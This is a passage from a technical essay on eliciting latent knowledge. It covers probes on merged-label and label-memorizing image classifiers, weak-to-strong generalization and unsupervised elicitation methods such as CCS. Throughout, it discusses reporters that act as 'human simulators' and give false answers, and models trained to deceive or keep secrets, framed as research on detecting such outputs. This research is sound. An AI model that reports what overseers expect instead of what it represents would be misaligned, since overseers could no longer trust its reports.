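| Probe on the best untrained layer | 94 | 54 |
| Probe for arbitrary labels | 56 | 55 |
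| Label changes when the probed feature is reversed | 2 | 81 |
| Label changes after a random move of equal size | 2 | 3 |

The colour probe reveals little about what the first network learned. A linear classifier on the pixels does almost as well, and training the network lowered the probe's accuracy from 94% to 90%. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of a 90% score is about one percentage point, so the drop is probably real. Reversing the colour has no more effect on the network's label than a random move.

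The 90% means much more for the symbols. The match is barely readable from the pixels or the untrained network, so training must have made it readable. Reversing the match usually changes the label, as it should if the network combines the match with the colour. Neither colour nor the match predicts the label on its own here, so a network that assigns the labels accurately has to use both.

The probe for matching symbols has to be trained on both labels together. Within the first label, every matching pair is red and every non-matching pair is blue, so a probe trained on that label alone could score perfectly by detecting colour. The same problem can arise in any merged-label experiment that separates subclasses one label at a time, if an easier feature divides them in the same way.

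### Whether a small network knows anything

Even the result for the symbols doesn't settle whether "knows" is the right word. When ARC announced its ELK prize, it described the goal as honest answers to questions whose correct answer is "unambiguous and known by the model". In the discussion of the prize, a reader asked whether researchers had fully identified the latent knowledge of any existing model, such as a small language model.

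One reply was probably by Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the ELK report with Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, since its writer invited "Paul/Mark" to correct it. The writer answered no for any small but interesting neural network, but leaned towards yes for a linear regression with features chosen by people, while calling the question somewhat philosophical in that case. The writer added that ELK in a sense only starts to apply to fairly smart models, which can talk about hypothetical situations.

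Another commenter, apparently one of her co-authors, agreed that it is harder to say what a model "really" knows when the model is less capable. This was one reason the report used very smart models, since they definitely know many things and a failure to elicit that knowledge is easy to recognise. But the commenter thought the spirit of the problem applies even to very tiny models, which are probably interesting to study.

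According to a further reply, logistic regression has no latent knowledge, but a fully linear network with three layers has some, as does a two-layer network that solves many related problems. The three-layer network produces intermediate results, and a person can ask what they represent, even though the three layers can be multiplied together into one matrix that gives the same outputs. A logistic regression computes only a score from its input features and turns that score directly into its output.

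By that standard, a merged-label image classifier has latent knowledge even though it cannot discuss a hypothetical. The replies differ less than they seem to, because the one that reserves ELK for smart models also says that no one has identified everything a small network knows.

An elicitation method may fail on a small network because the network never computed the answer, which makes failures hard for an experimenter to interpret. A method that did not report colour in the hats-and-shoes network would miss information that is readable but not needed for the network's labels. Failing to report the match in the symbols network would count against the method, because the network can't assign its labels accurately without that information.

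## Classifiers trained to give wrong labels

A merged-label classifier's output leaves out the subclass but doesn't misstate it. If class 1 covers aeroplanes and dogs, "class 1" is a correct answer for a dog, and a probe that reads "dog" from the activations only adds detail. A human simulator in the SmartVault would be worse, because it would falsely report that the diamond was in place after a thief had taken it. A probe that recovers the truth will contradict that report, and someone then has to decide which to believe.

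Image classifiers trained on wrong labels give false outputs. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit randomly shuffled training labels perfectly, though they then make many errors on new images. Researchers call this memorization. Alain and Bengio chose not to probe such networks because they expected the measurements to be "entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) did probe such networks in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that a probe on a hidden layer often identifies the true class of a new image more accurately than the network's output does, and they call this hidden ability latent generalization.

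### Networks, data and corruption rates

The experiments cover eight combinations of network and data:

- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10
- a small convolutional network (CNN) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10
- AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes
- ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained each model at corruption rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, except ResNet-18, which they did not train at 100%. At rate p, they replaced each training label with probability p, drawing the new label at random from all K classes. The draw sometimes returns the original label, so the expected share of wrong labels is p(1 - 1/K). With ten classes, a rate of 40% makes 36% of the labels wrong, and 80% makes 72% wrong.

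The researchers trained the network until it fitted 99% to 100% of the corrupted labels, or for 500 epochs. They left out common safeguards against overfitting, so their networks are less accurate than usual even with clean labels. For example, ResNet-18 reached only 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### The MASC probe

Their probe, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC), works on one layer at a time:

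1. Run the training images through the frozen network, record the activations and group them by label.
2. Add the negative of every vector to its group, which centres the group on zero.
3. Find the group's principal components, the directions at right angles to one another along which it varies most. Keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. They define a flat subspace through the origin, one for each label.
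4. Project a new image's activation vector onto each subspace and choose the label for which the vector makes the smallest angle with its projection.

Let h be the activation vector and p₁, ..., p_k the components for one label, each of length 1. The cosine of the angle is the length of the projection divided by the length of h. The length of h is the same for every label, so the smallest angle belongs to the label with the largest value of

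(h·p₁)² + ... + (h·p_k)².

Each score is a sum of squares, which makes MASC a quadratic classifier. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) prove this in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* and point out that it complicates their earlier result, because a quadratic probe can compute functions that a linear one can't. Suppose h has two coordinates, and the subspaces for two labels are the diagonal lines through (1, 1) and (1, -1). The scores are (h₁ + h₂)²/2 and (h₁ - h₂)²/2, and their difference is 2h₁h₂. MASC therefore chooses the label according to whether the coordinates have the same sign. Like a probe with a hidden layer, it can compute an XOR that the network never computed.

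### Which labels the probes had

Ketha and Ramaswamy built two versions of MASC. One groups the training images by the corrupted labels used to train the network, and the other groups them by the correct labels. The first version doesn't require knowing which labels are correct, so only that version bears on whether someone could elicit the true class without already knowing it.

The table shows percentage accuracy on new images, scored against the true classes. Each probe figure is the network's accuracy plus the reported gain.

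| Network and data | Source of the answer | 20% corrupted | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Network's output | 87.4 | 73.3 | 54.2 | 32.1 |
| | MASC, corrupted labels | 96.9 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| | MASC, correct labels | 97.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Network's output | 77.7 | 61.4 | 43.3 | 25.6 |
| | MASC, corrupted labels | 83.6 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
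| | MASC, correct labels | 84.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 79.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Network's output | 67.4 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| | MASC, corrupted labels | 67.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| | MASC, correct labels | 69.4 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Network's output | 28.4 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| | MASC, corrupted labels | 38.0 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| | MASC, correct labels | 39.5 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 15.0 |

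Across all eight combinations and these four rates, the corrupted-label probe did better than the network on at least one layer in every case except ResNet-18 at 20%. However, the figures are for the layer where the probe was most accurate on the correctly labelled test images. Someone without correct labels could not choose the layer this way, and on some layers the probe did worse than the network.

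Correct-label MASC can succeed even when the network's training labels contain no information about which digit a picture shows. When every training label was drawn at random, the MLP's accuracy on new digits was at chance, but correct-label MASC reached 95% on the MLP's last hidden layer. The classes must therefore have come from the probe's labels.

### Why a probe can learn the truth from wrong labels

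A short calculation shows why corrupted labels can still produce a good probe. Suppose the K classes are equally common, and a training image's activations don't depend on whether its label is wrong. At a corruption rate of 40%, 64% of the images labelled "3" are 3s, and each of the other nine digits makes up 4%. In general, if μ_c is the mean activation vector of true class c, the mean of the images labelled c is

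m_c = (1 - p)μ_c + (p/K)(μ₁ + ... + μ_K).

The second term is the same for every label, so a probe that scores a new image by h·m_c will rank the classes exactly as it would with the clean means, unless p is 1. Corruption shrinks the differences between the scores, so chance variation can more easily change the ranking, but it doesn't favour any wrong class. MASC uses principal components instead of means but benefits from the same averaging.

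This helps explain how a probe can outperform a network trained on the same labels. The network has enough parameters to fit each wrong label separately, while a probe that summarises whole groups fits them less easily. Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried a probe that assigns each image to the nearest class mean, and it usually did better than MASC on the convolutional networks.

The calculation assumes that the layer has not rearranged the training images to fit their wrong labels. It also does not rely on training, so the same averaging would work on an untrained network.

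### A linear probe, and the exception of ResNet-18

To test whether MASC depended on its quadratic form, Ketha and Ramaswamy designed a linear counterpart, the Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier (VeLPIC). It keeps only the first principal component for each label and reverses that vector if the label's training images have a negative average projection onto it. VeLPIC then chooses the label c with the largest v_c·h, where v_c is the resulting vector for that label. Like MASC, it uses the corrupted labels.

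VeLPIC often beat MASC, especially at high corruption rates, so a linear probe can recover the true class from many layers. VeLPIC also almost always beat logistic regression, the usual linear probe, at high corruption rates and late in training. The accuracy of logistic regression trained on the corrupted labels often fell along with the network's own. Ketha and Ramaswamy speculate that minimising a loss on wrong labels pushes a probe towards reproducing them.

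ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was the main exception. MASC did best on the activations just before the first block with a shortcut and on that block's output, and it beat VeLPIC substantially on both. Each of these layers has 16,384 values per image. In later layers, no probe beat the network's own output. The recovery from ResNet-18 so far depends on a quadratic probe applied near the input, though another linear probe might do better on the early layers.

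### The time course and the untrained baseline

When some labels are wrong, a network's accuracy on new images rises early in training, peaks and then falls. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Krueger, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) had found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorize noise. Ketha and Ramaswamy applied their probes to copies of the networks saved throughout training. In most networks, MASC's accuracy rose with the network's own to the early peak, then fell less steeply and levelled off higher.

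The recoverable accuracy is therefore largely left over from earlier in training, when the network's outputs were more accurate. With 80% corruption, the MLP classified over 90% of new MNIST digits correctly at its early peak, whereas MASC reached 83.4% after training had finished. Stopping training early would have worked better than probing later, but knowing when to stop would require correct labels or another reliable sign.

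The saved copies include the network before training, which provides an untrained baseline that most merged-label experiments lack. This baseline weakens the result considerably, because at corruption rates above about 20%, corrupted-label MASC on a network with random weights outperformed the output of the fully trained network. A probe that outperforms the trained network's output may therefore not depend on training at all.

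MASC was more accurate on the best trained layer than on the best untrained one except in four cases: the MLP on both of its data sets at 80% corruption, and AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 60% and 80%. The MLP's 83.4% is one of the largest gains in the table, but it is lower than the same probe's accuracy on the best untrained layer. VeLPIC had only one exception, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80%, so it gives better evidence that the networks learned something their outputs don't show.

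For ResNet-18, MASC's accuracy just before the first block hardly changed during training. At the higher corruption rates, MASC on the early layers of the untrained network already beat the best accuracy the network's output reached. Much of the 43.9% in the table probably comes from the pictures and the architecture.

### Images whose false labels the network memorized

The test images are an imperfect stand-in for false reports, because training never rewarded the network for getting them wrong. Its errors on them are a side effect of what it learned from the training images. The wrongly labelled training images are a closer match to false reports, because the loss rewards the network for giving a false answer to each one. Ketha and Ramaswamy report how many of these images corrupted-label MASC assigned to the true class. They chose the layer using a fifth of the correctly labelled test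 images.

| Wrongly labelled training images recovered (%) | 20% corrupted | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 93.7 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 72.1 |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 81.4 | 79.2 | 76.2 | 66.2 |
| MLP, MNIST | 77.6 | 38.7 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 17.7 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The CNN results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the clearest cases in which a network outputs a false label but the true one can be recovered. However, there are no figures for an untrained network on these images, and digits are easy to classify from the pixels alone.

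The low figures may mean that the layer moved the images to fit their false labels, or that MASC itself memorized those labels. If a picture of a cat has the label "ship", the subspace for "ship" is built partly from that picture, so the picture is bound to lie close to it. Results for the MLP on CIFAR-10 suggest the second explanation. At 20% corruption, correct-label MASC classified 99.1% of the wrongly labelled training images correctly but only about 54% of new images, so it seems to reproduce whichever labels it receives. Building the subspaces from half the training images and testing them on the other half would remove this problem.

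The choice of layer also matters. At 40% corruption, MASC on a middle layer of the MLP matched the true labels of over 90% of the MNIST training images. Only 64% of the images had correct labels to begin with, so MASC must have recovered the true labels of at least 72% of the mislabeled images, compared with 38.7% on the layer that was best for new images. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in small language models that had memorized wrong sums. A middle layer still gave the first digit of the correct sum about half the time.

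Someone without the true labels would also have to know when to trust the probe over the given label. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 20% label corruption, MASC corrected 5.9% of the wrong labels but changed 24.5% of the right ones to wrong ones.

### Editing the weights so that the outputs improve

VeLPIC is linear, so it can replace the network's final map, Wh + b. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced each class's row of W with its VeLPIC vector, v_c, and set b to zero. The network then picks the class with the largest v_c·h, as VeLPIC does on the last layer. MASC can't replace the final map this way because its scores are quadratic.

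In most cases, the edit raised accuracy on new images throughout the later part of training, without any retraining. For several networks, the researchers also checked how often the edited outputs matched the corrupted training labels. Except at 100% corruption, agreement levelled off near the share of labels that were still true. This is the expected result if the edited network gave the true class for nearly all its training images, including those it had memorized under a false label.

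This case goes beyond an ordinary probe result mainly because the network's outputs improved. A probe shows that information is readable, while the edit makes the network use that information in its existing outputs, with no labels beyond the corrupted ones. In these networks, changing the final map alone restored much of the lost accuracy. The same edit could not make a merged-label classifier report "dog", because that classifier has no output for dogs. An experimenter would have to add one, as Müller and colleagues did before training.

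The edited network gives the same answers as the probe because its new final map is the probe, so the match doesn't show that the original network was using the information. The edit also works only if the last layer contains better information than the network's current output. ResNet-18's last layer did not, and the edit often lowered the network's accuracy, especially at low corruption rates.

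In a further test with one run per setting, Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit after 40 epochs and then resumed training on the corrupted labels for another 60. Accuracy jumped and then usually declined, though often not as far as without the edit. The CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the gain at low and moderate corruption rates. The CNN on CIFAR-10 soon returned to the accuracy curve it followed without the edit, and the MLP on CIFAR-10 at 80% corruption ended up less accurate than it would have been without the edit.

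Changing weights to undo memorization has a precedent. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) located memorization mainly in the deeper layers and predicted that resetting the last few layers to their weights from an earlier epoch would restore accuracy. That requires a saved copy of the network from that epoch, whereas the VeLPIC edit needs only the training data. Memorization may also affect the early layers more than the 2021 paper suggests. In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026) combined layers from networks trained on clean and noisy labels and found that cleaning the early layers could drastically reduce memorization.

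### Random errors and false reports

Random corruption makes the truth unusually easy to recover. Even at a corruption rate of 80%, 28% of the images labelled "3" are 3s and only 8% are 8s, so the true class is still the most common one under each label. A systematic labelling error can make a wrong class the most common one. Random errors also follow no rule that a reporter could apply to new images, so the reporter can't learn a human simulator from them.

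In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared random label errors with errors that depend on the picture. They put a pink pixel in each CIFAR-10 photograph and made its position the correct label. In some runs they replaced labels at random, and in others with the class of the object in the photograph. They trained the networks with DivideMix, which treats examples with doubtful labels as unlabelled, and then fitted a linear model to the hidden activations using a small set of correct labels.

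With 80% random noise, the linear model recovered the pixel's position from a convolutional network with 100% accuracy. When 75% of the labels were replaced with the object's class, accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 10% for guessing. The same replacement did not reduce accuracy for an MLP, which learns the pixel's position more easily than the object's class. Random noise at a rate of 90% could also prevent the linear model from recovering the position from the convolutional network. Still, false labels that follow a pattern the network learns easily can leave much less information about the correct labels in its hidden layers than a similar amount of random error.

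The corrupted-label networks also faced no adversarial pressure. Their loss rewarded false outputs for certain training images, but it didn't reward hiding the true class from a probe. This makes them different from a model trained to deceive, even though both give false answers.

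## When nobody can supply correct labels for the probe

Training a probe on correct subclass labels avoids the hard part of ELK, because nobody can supply such labels for the most skilful tampering in the SmartVault example. The probe's accuracy is still useful as a ceiling for other methods on the same layer.

The memorization experiments came closer, because some of their probes learned from wrong labels. But those labels were wrong at random, while people's mistakes tend to follow patterns that a probe can learn.

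### A labeller who mistakes cats for ships

Suppose a network has one merged label for cats and ships, and an experimenter wants a probe that separates them. A labeller labels 500 pictures of cats and 500 of ships. In 100 of the cat pictures, the cat is sitting beside water, and the labeller calls these ships. The probe's training set then has 400 cat labels and 600 ship labels.

If the network represents cats and ships correctly, a direct translator matches 900 of these labels. A human simulator, which gives the labeller's answer, matches all 1,000. If each is 99% confident in every answer, the average cross-entropy loss is about 0.47 for the direct translator and 0.01 for the human simulator. Lowering the direct translator's confidence to 90%, the best uniform value, only reduces its loss to about 0.33. More labels don't help if the labeller keeps making the same mistake, because 10,000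 pictures would contain 1,000 mismatches.

Asking the labeller to skip doubtful pictures wouldn't remove the cats beside water, because this labeller has no doubts about them. Even if someone removed those 100 pictures, the two reporters would give identical answers on the other 900. Training would then produce whichever reporter is easier for the probe to learn, which could well be the wrong one. If every ship picture shows water and the other 400 cat pictures don't, a probe that only detects water will match all 1,000 of the original labels.

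Scoring a probe the usual way, on new pictures in the same proportions, could hide the problem. The human simulator is right about 90% of the time on those pictures, which would look like a good result in most merged-label experiments. It differs from the direct translator only on the cats beside water, where it scores zero and the direct translator scores 100%.

### A weak network as the labeller

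*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., OpenAI, 2023; presented at ICML 2024) tests what happens when a strong model learns from a labeller that makes mistakes. A weak model supplies the labels in place of a human. Most of the experiments fine-tune language models, but one trains linear probes on an image network, which makes it close to a merged-label test.

AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs with ImageNet classes. The stronger models had learned from unlabelled images by a method called DINO, so nobody had trained them to recognise those classes. Burns and colleagues froze these models, trained linear probes on their representations using AlexNet's labels, and tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the correct labels.

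They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy - labeller's accuracy) / (ceiling - labeller's accuracy)

The student is the probe trained on AlexNet's labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the probe trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student was no more accurate than AlexNet, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling. All figures in the table are percentages.

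| Strong model | AlexNet | Probe with AlexNet's labels | Probe with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

Both probes were more accurate than AlexNet, which supplied their training labels. The ViT-B/8 probe must have corrected AlexNet on at least 7.6% of the test images, or more than a sixth of those AlexNet got wrong. Its accuracy was still more than ten percentage points below that of a probe trained on the same representation with correct labels. The stronger model gained more accuracy over AlexNet but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and what it achieved with correct labels.

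The result counts against the most pessimistic reading of the cats-and-ships example, that a probe always copies its labeller. A probe can copy the cats-and-ships labeller just by detecting water, but a linear probe on DINO's representation may have no simple way to reproduce AlexNet's mistakes, because those depend on AlexNet's own features.

### When the labeller's mistakes are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested this with a language model's representation of science questions. The labeller was a linear probe given only the first part of the representation, while the student was given all of it. The student could therefore reproduce the labeller exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the labeller. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the labeller's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added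 random errors to the labels of a probe given 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the probe itself, so it had averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question giving the weak model's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. An extra loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions had recovered about 80% on the original tasks, but it recovered only 4.6% here. Burns and colleagues identify this copying with ARC's human simulator. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, and warn that their own results may be too optimistic because their students had no training in predicting the weak models.

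*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) repeated the image experiment but changed how the final classifier learns from AlexNet's labels, and got a higher accuracy with ViT-B/8. The students that fitted AlexNet's labels less closely were more accurate.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) also found a clear gain on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A ViT-B/8 student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for AlexNet and 74.5% for the student trained on correct labels. Jeon and colleagues then had AlexNet label photographs altered in 19 ways, such as by blur, noise or frost, and used a DINO ResNet-50 as the student. The student did worse than AlexNet on 6 of the 19 alterations when they used AlexNet as Burns and colleagues had, and on 14 when they first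 retrained AlexNet's final layer. When the results of the two set-ups were averaged, the student did worse on 11.

The worst case was a blur that resembles the view through rough glass. AlexNet with the retrained layer classified 9.6% of these pictures correctly, the student 7.8%, and a probe trained on correct labels 31.8%. The strong model's representation evidently contained much more information than the student learned to extract. If AlexNet's errors had been spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the correct class would still have been the most common label for each kind of object. The student's failure therefore suggests that AlexNet's errors followed a pattern, although so few correct labels would make any probe less accurate.

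Using several labellers can help. On three collections of photographs with natural changes, such as a new hospital or camera location, students trained the plain way recovered 1.8% of the gap on average. Learning how much weight to give each of three weak labellers raised this to 16.1%. But if all three labellers mistake cats beside water for ships, reweighting them can't correct the error.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations for the gains: the student can represent more than its supervisor, its training penalizes complexity more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse simple image networks and find that, when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues.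 This resembles the early peak in the networks that memorized corrupted labels.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study labellers that have seen too few examples of a minority group, which could plausibly lead someone to misjudge cats beside water. They improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. This would help with the cats only if the student were less confident about them, but a student that had learned to detect water would be just as confident about them. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still tend to perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the data change.

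### Removing the labels altogether

A labeller's mistakes can't affect a method that uses no labels. Clustering is one such method, although the Cluster-and-Linear-Probe test still required the number of clusters in advance. For language models, researchers have developed unsupervised elicitation, which tries to find what a model represents as true without using true-or-false labels.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of these methods on Llama 3.1 language models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each claim into two prompts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts from each prompt's activations the average for that ending, so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate. It then trains a linear probe to give the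 two prompts confident and opposite scores. A related method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the difference between the two prompts' activations varies most across claims. In bootstrapped prompting, the model answers questions, sees its own answers as examples, and answers again over several rounds.

The study also covers easy-to-hard methods, which use correct labels only for simple cases. The main one trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder questions. Some others combined easy labels with CCS or pooled the scores of many probes. Probes and prompts with access to the correct answers served as performance ceilings.

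Truth has the property that CCS looks for, since "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to the same question. But other features have it too. If the prompt includes a professor's opinion, one answer agrees with it and the other doesn't. The CCS loss doesn't favour truth over agreement with the professor, so which feature CCS finds depends on which stands out more in the activations.

**Prominent features other than truth.** Canavan and colleagues used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. When they added a sentence in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

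They also used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the pooled PCA probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On comments from news sites, nearly every method tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

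**Unbalanced data.** If every claim in the training set is correct, then all the "Yes" prompts are true and all the "No" prompts are false. Subtracting the average for each ending should then remove much of the information about truth along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA did get worse when all the mathematics solutions were correct, but they did as well as before or better when all the solutions were wrong, even though the same argument applies to that case.

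The results were poorer on a more realistic task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, and only with the larger model, where it reached 0.87. With the smaller model it reached 0.67. The unsupervised methods were weak even on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary, attributes this partly to prominent features such as answer length.

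**Questions without a definite answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and value judgements scores in between. They measured this with

R = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G - μ_P)²),

where G is the set of scores for mathematics, P the set for politics, and μ_G and μ_P their averages. R approaches 1 if the political scores all lie close to the mathematics average. It is 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution, and falls towards zero if a method mainly separates mathematics from politics.

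Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had an R below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems. CCS mostly separated the two subjects. Bootstrapped prompting ended up treating all the politically liberal answers as correct. The combined and pooled methods sometimes did better, but none was reliable on all three kinds of data. The study didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which might do better.

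### Why merged-label tests are usually easier

Most merged-label experiments avoid all three difficulties. In the CIFAR-10 pairs, for example, the subclasses are equally common and very different from each other. Every picture also belongs to exactly one subclass, so a method never needs to report that the question has no answer. A k-means search for cats and ships would put a picture of an empty beach in one of the two clusters without indicating that it shows neither.

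Some experiments are each harder in one way. Crabs and lobsters don't stand out from each other, CelebA's faces have no single correct division, and in the chest X-rays the drain is more prominent than the condition it treats. But none combines all three difficulties and also limits which labels the probe can use.

Imbalance between two subclasses can make the difference between them less prominent in the activations. If one subclass makes up a share p of the images, and its mean activation is a distance d from the other's, the separation contributes p(1 - p)d² to the variance. The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 for two equal subclasses but 0.0475 when one makes up 5% of the images. To contribute as much variance as an even split, the means would have to be about 2.3 times as far apart at 5%, and about 16 times as far apart at one image in a thousand. PCA finds directions of high variance, and k-means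 reduces the variance within clusters, so both tend to miss a rare subclass even when a probe with correct labels could find it easily.

### Two uses of the answer key

A defender of merged-label tests can reply that every testbed needs known answers. Canavan and colleagues also scored their methods against correct labels, and Burns and colleagues needed them to calculate the gap recovered. If a method fails in real use, where nobody has the answers, the failure may go unnoticed until it does serious harm. Researchers can catch such failures beforehand by testing the method where the answers are known.

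This reply succeeds if the experimenter uses the correct labels only to score the results. It has a problem if the labels also shape the method, and training the probe on them is only the most obvious way they can. Ketha and Ramaswamy used correctly labelled images to choose the layer with the best probe accuracy. In the MNIST re-implementation of subclass distillation, the weight on the auxiliary loss was chosen by how well the true digits were recovered. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment improved their students significantly, but they called this "cheating" because it relied on the correct labels.

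Even the unsupervised elicitation study used the answer key in this way. Canavan and colleagues took activations from the layer where CCS did best on the original mathematics problems. CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so they chose the end that gave the higher AUROC. A probe that ranked false claims above true ones 70% of the time would score 0.7 instead of 0.3. Choosing the end this way can only raise a method's score, so it can't explain the failures they found.

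Small choices, such as which layer to report, can also make a useless method appear to work. Suppose a method guesses at random on 100 disputed pictures, and an experimenter tries it on 20 layers. Each layer's score will average 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the layers' guesses are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 59%. Neighbouring layers usually make similar guesses, so the real inflation would be smaller, but reporting only the best layer would still overstate the result.

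Researchers can use the answer key to develop a method if they run the final test on different data. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct labels while refining their methods, but held back both their largest model (GPT-4) and about half of the language tasks until later. People who supervise an advanced model could do something similar, because they would know the right answers to many easy questions.

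### A harder merged-label test

An experimenter can turn the cat and ship example into a test closer to ELK. The network learns two merged labels, one for cats and ships and the other for dogs and trucks. Mixing animals and vehicles within each label makes it useful for the network to distinguish between them. The experimenter pastes the objects onto chosen backgrounds, so that some cats sit beside water and some ships stand in a dry dock.

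The conditions for the probe or clustering method are as follows:

- **Labels only on easy images.** The labeller sees cats away from water and ships on water, and gets them all right. The test asks whether a method trained on these pictures works on cats beside water, much as researchers have tested easy-to-hard transfer in language models that make systematic errors.
- **A systematically mistaken labeller.** In a second version, the labeller also labels some cats beside water and calls them all ships. The experimenter varies their number, starting with very few, to find out how many wrong labels turn a direct translator into a human simulator.
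- **Unequal subclasses.** Ships make up 95% of their merged label and cats 5%. The cats beside water are rarer still, like the tampering that fools a viewer of the SmartVault's camera.
- **A more prominent distractor.** Half of all the pictures have an orange tint, unrelated to what they show. The experimenter strengthens the tint until k-means with two clusters separates tinted from untinted pictures in a trial network, which then takes no further part in the test.
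- **Choices fixed in advance.** Before seeing any subclass labels for the test pictures, the experimenter fixes the layer, the number of clusters, the stopping time and the rule for naming clusters. The easy labels may inform these choices. If no number of clusters seems right, the experimenter can fix a short list and report every result.

Balanced test groups make the outcomes easy to tell apart, even though the training data are unbalanced. The table gives the percentage accuracy that four perfectly consistent reporters would have against the true subclasses.

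| Test pictures | Direct translator | Human simulator | Water detector | Tint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats away from water | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Cats beside water | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Ships on water | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Ships in a dry dock | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The pictures of ships in dry dock distinguish a human simulator from a simple water detector, because this labeller recognises a ship wherever it is. With 400 pictures in each group, the standard error of any score is at most 2.5 percentage points. The experimenter can add pictures of empty backgrounds to check whether a method gives them intermediate scores or confidently calls them cats or ships.

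If a probe trained on easy labels fails on the cats beside water, the network itself may not distinguish them from ships. To check, researchers can train another probe on correct labels from all four groups and test it on new pictures. Its score is the ceiling for the first probe. If it scores 95% on these cats and the first probe scores 10%, the information was readable and the easy labels led the first probe to the wrong feature. If both score 10%, the result cannot be used to judge the elicitation method. The test also needs an untrained baseline.

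Introducing the conditions one at a time, and then together, would show which causes a method to fail. The experimenter could also make the human simulator easier to learn by giving the network an extra output, trained to predict the labeller's answers on a separate set of pictures. The network would then represent the labeller's opinion as well as the object, much as a language model trained on human writing learns what people tend to believe. A probe would have to pick out the object even though the labeller's opinion fitted the probe's training labels at least as well.

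## Language models trained to answer falsely or keep a secret

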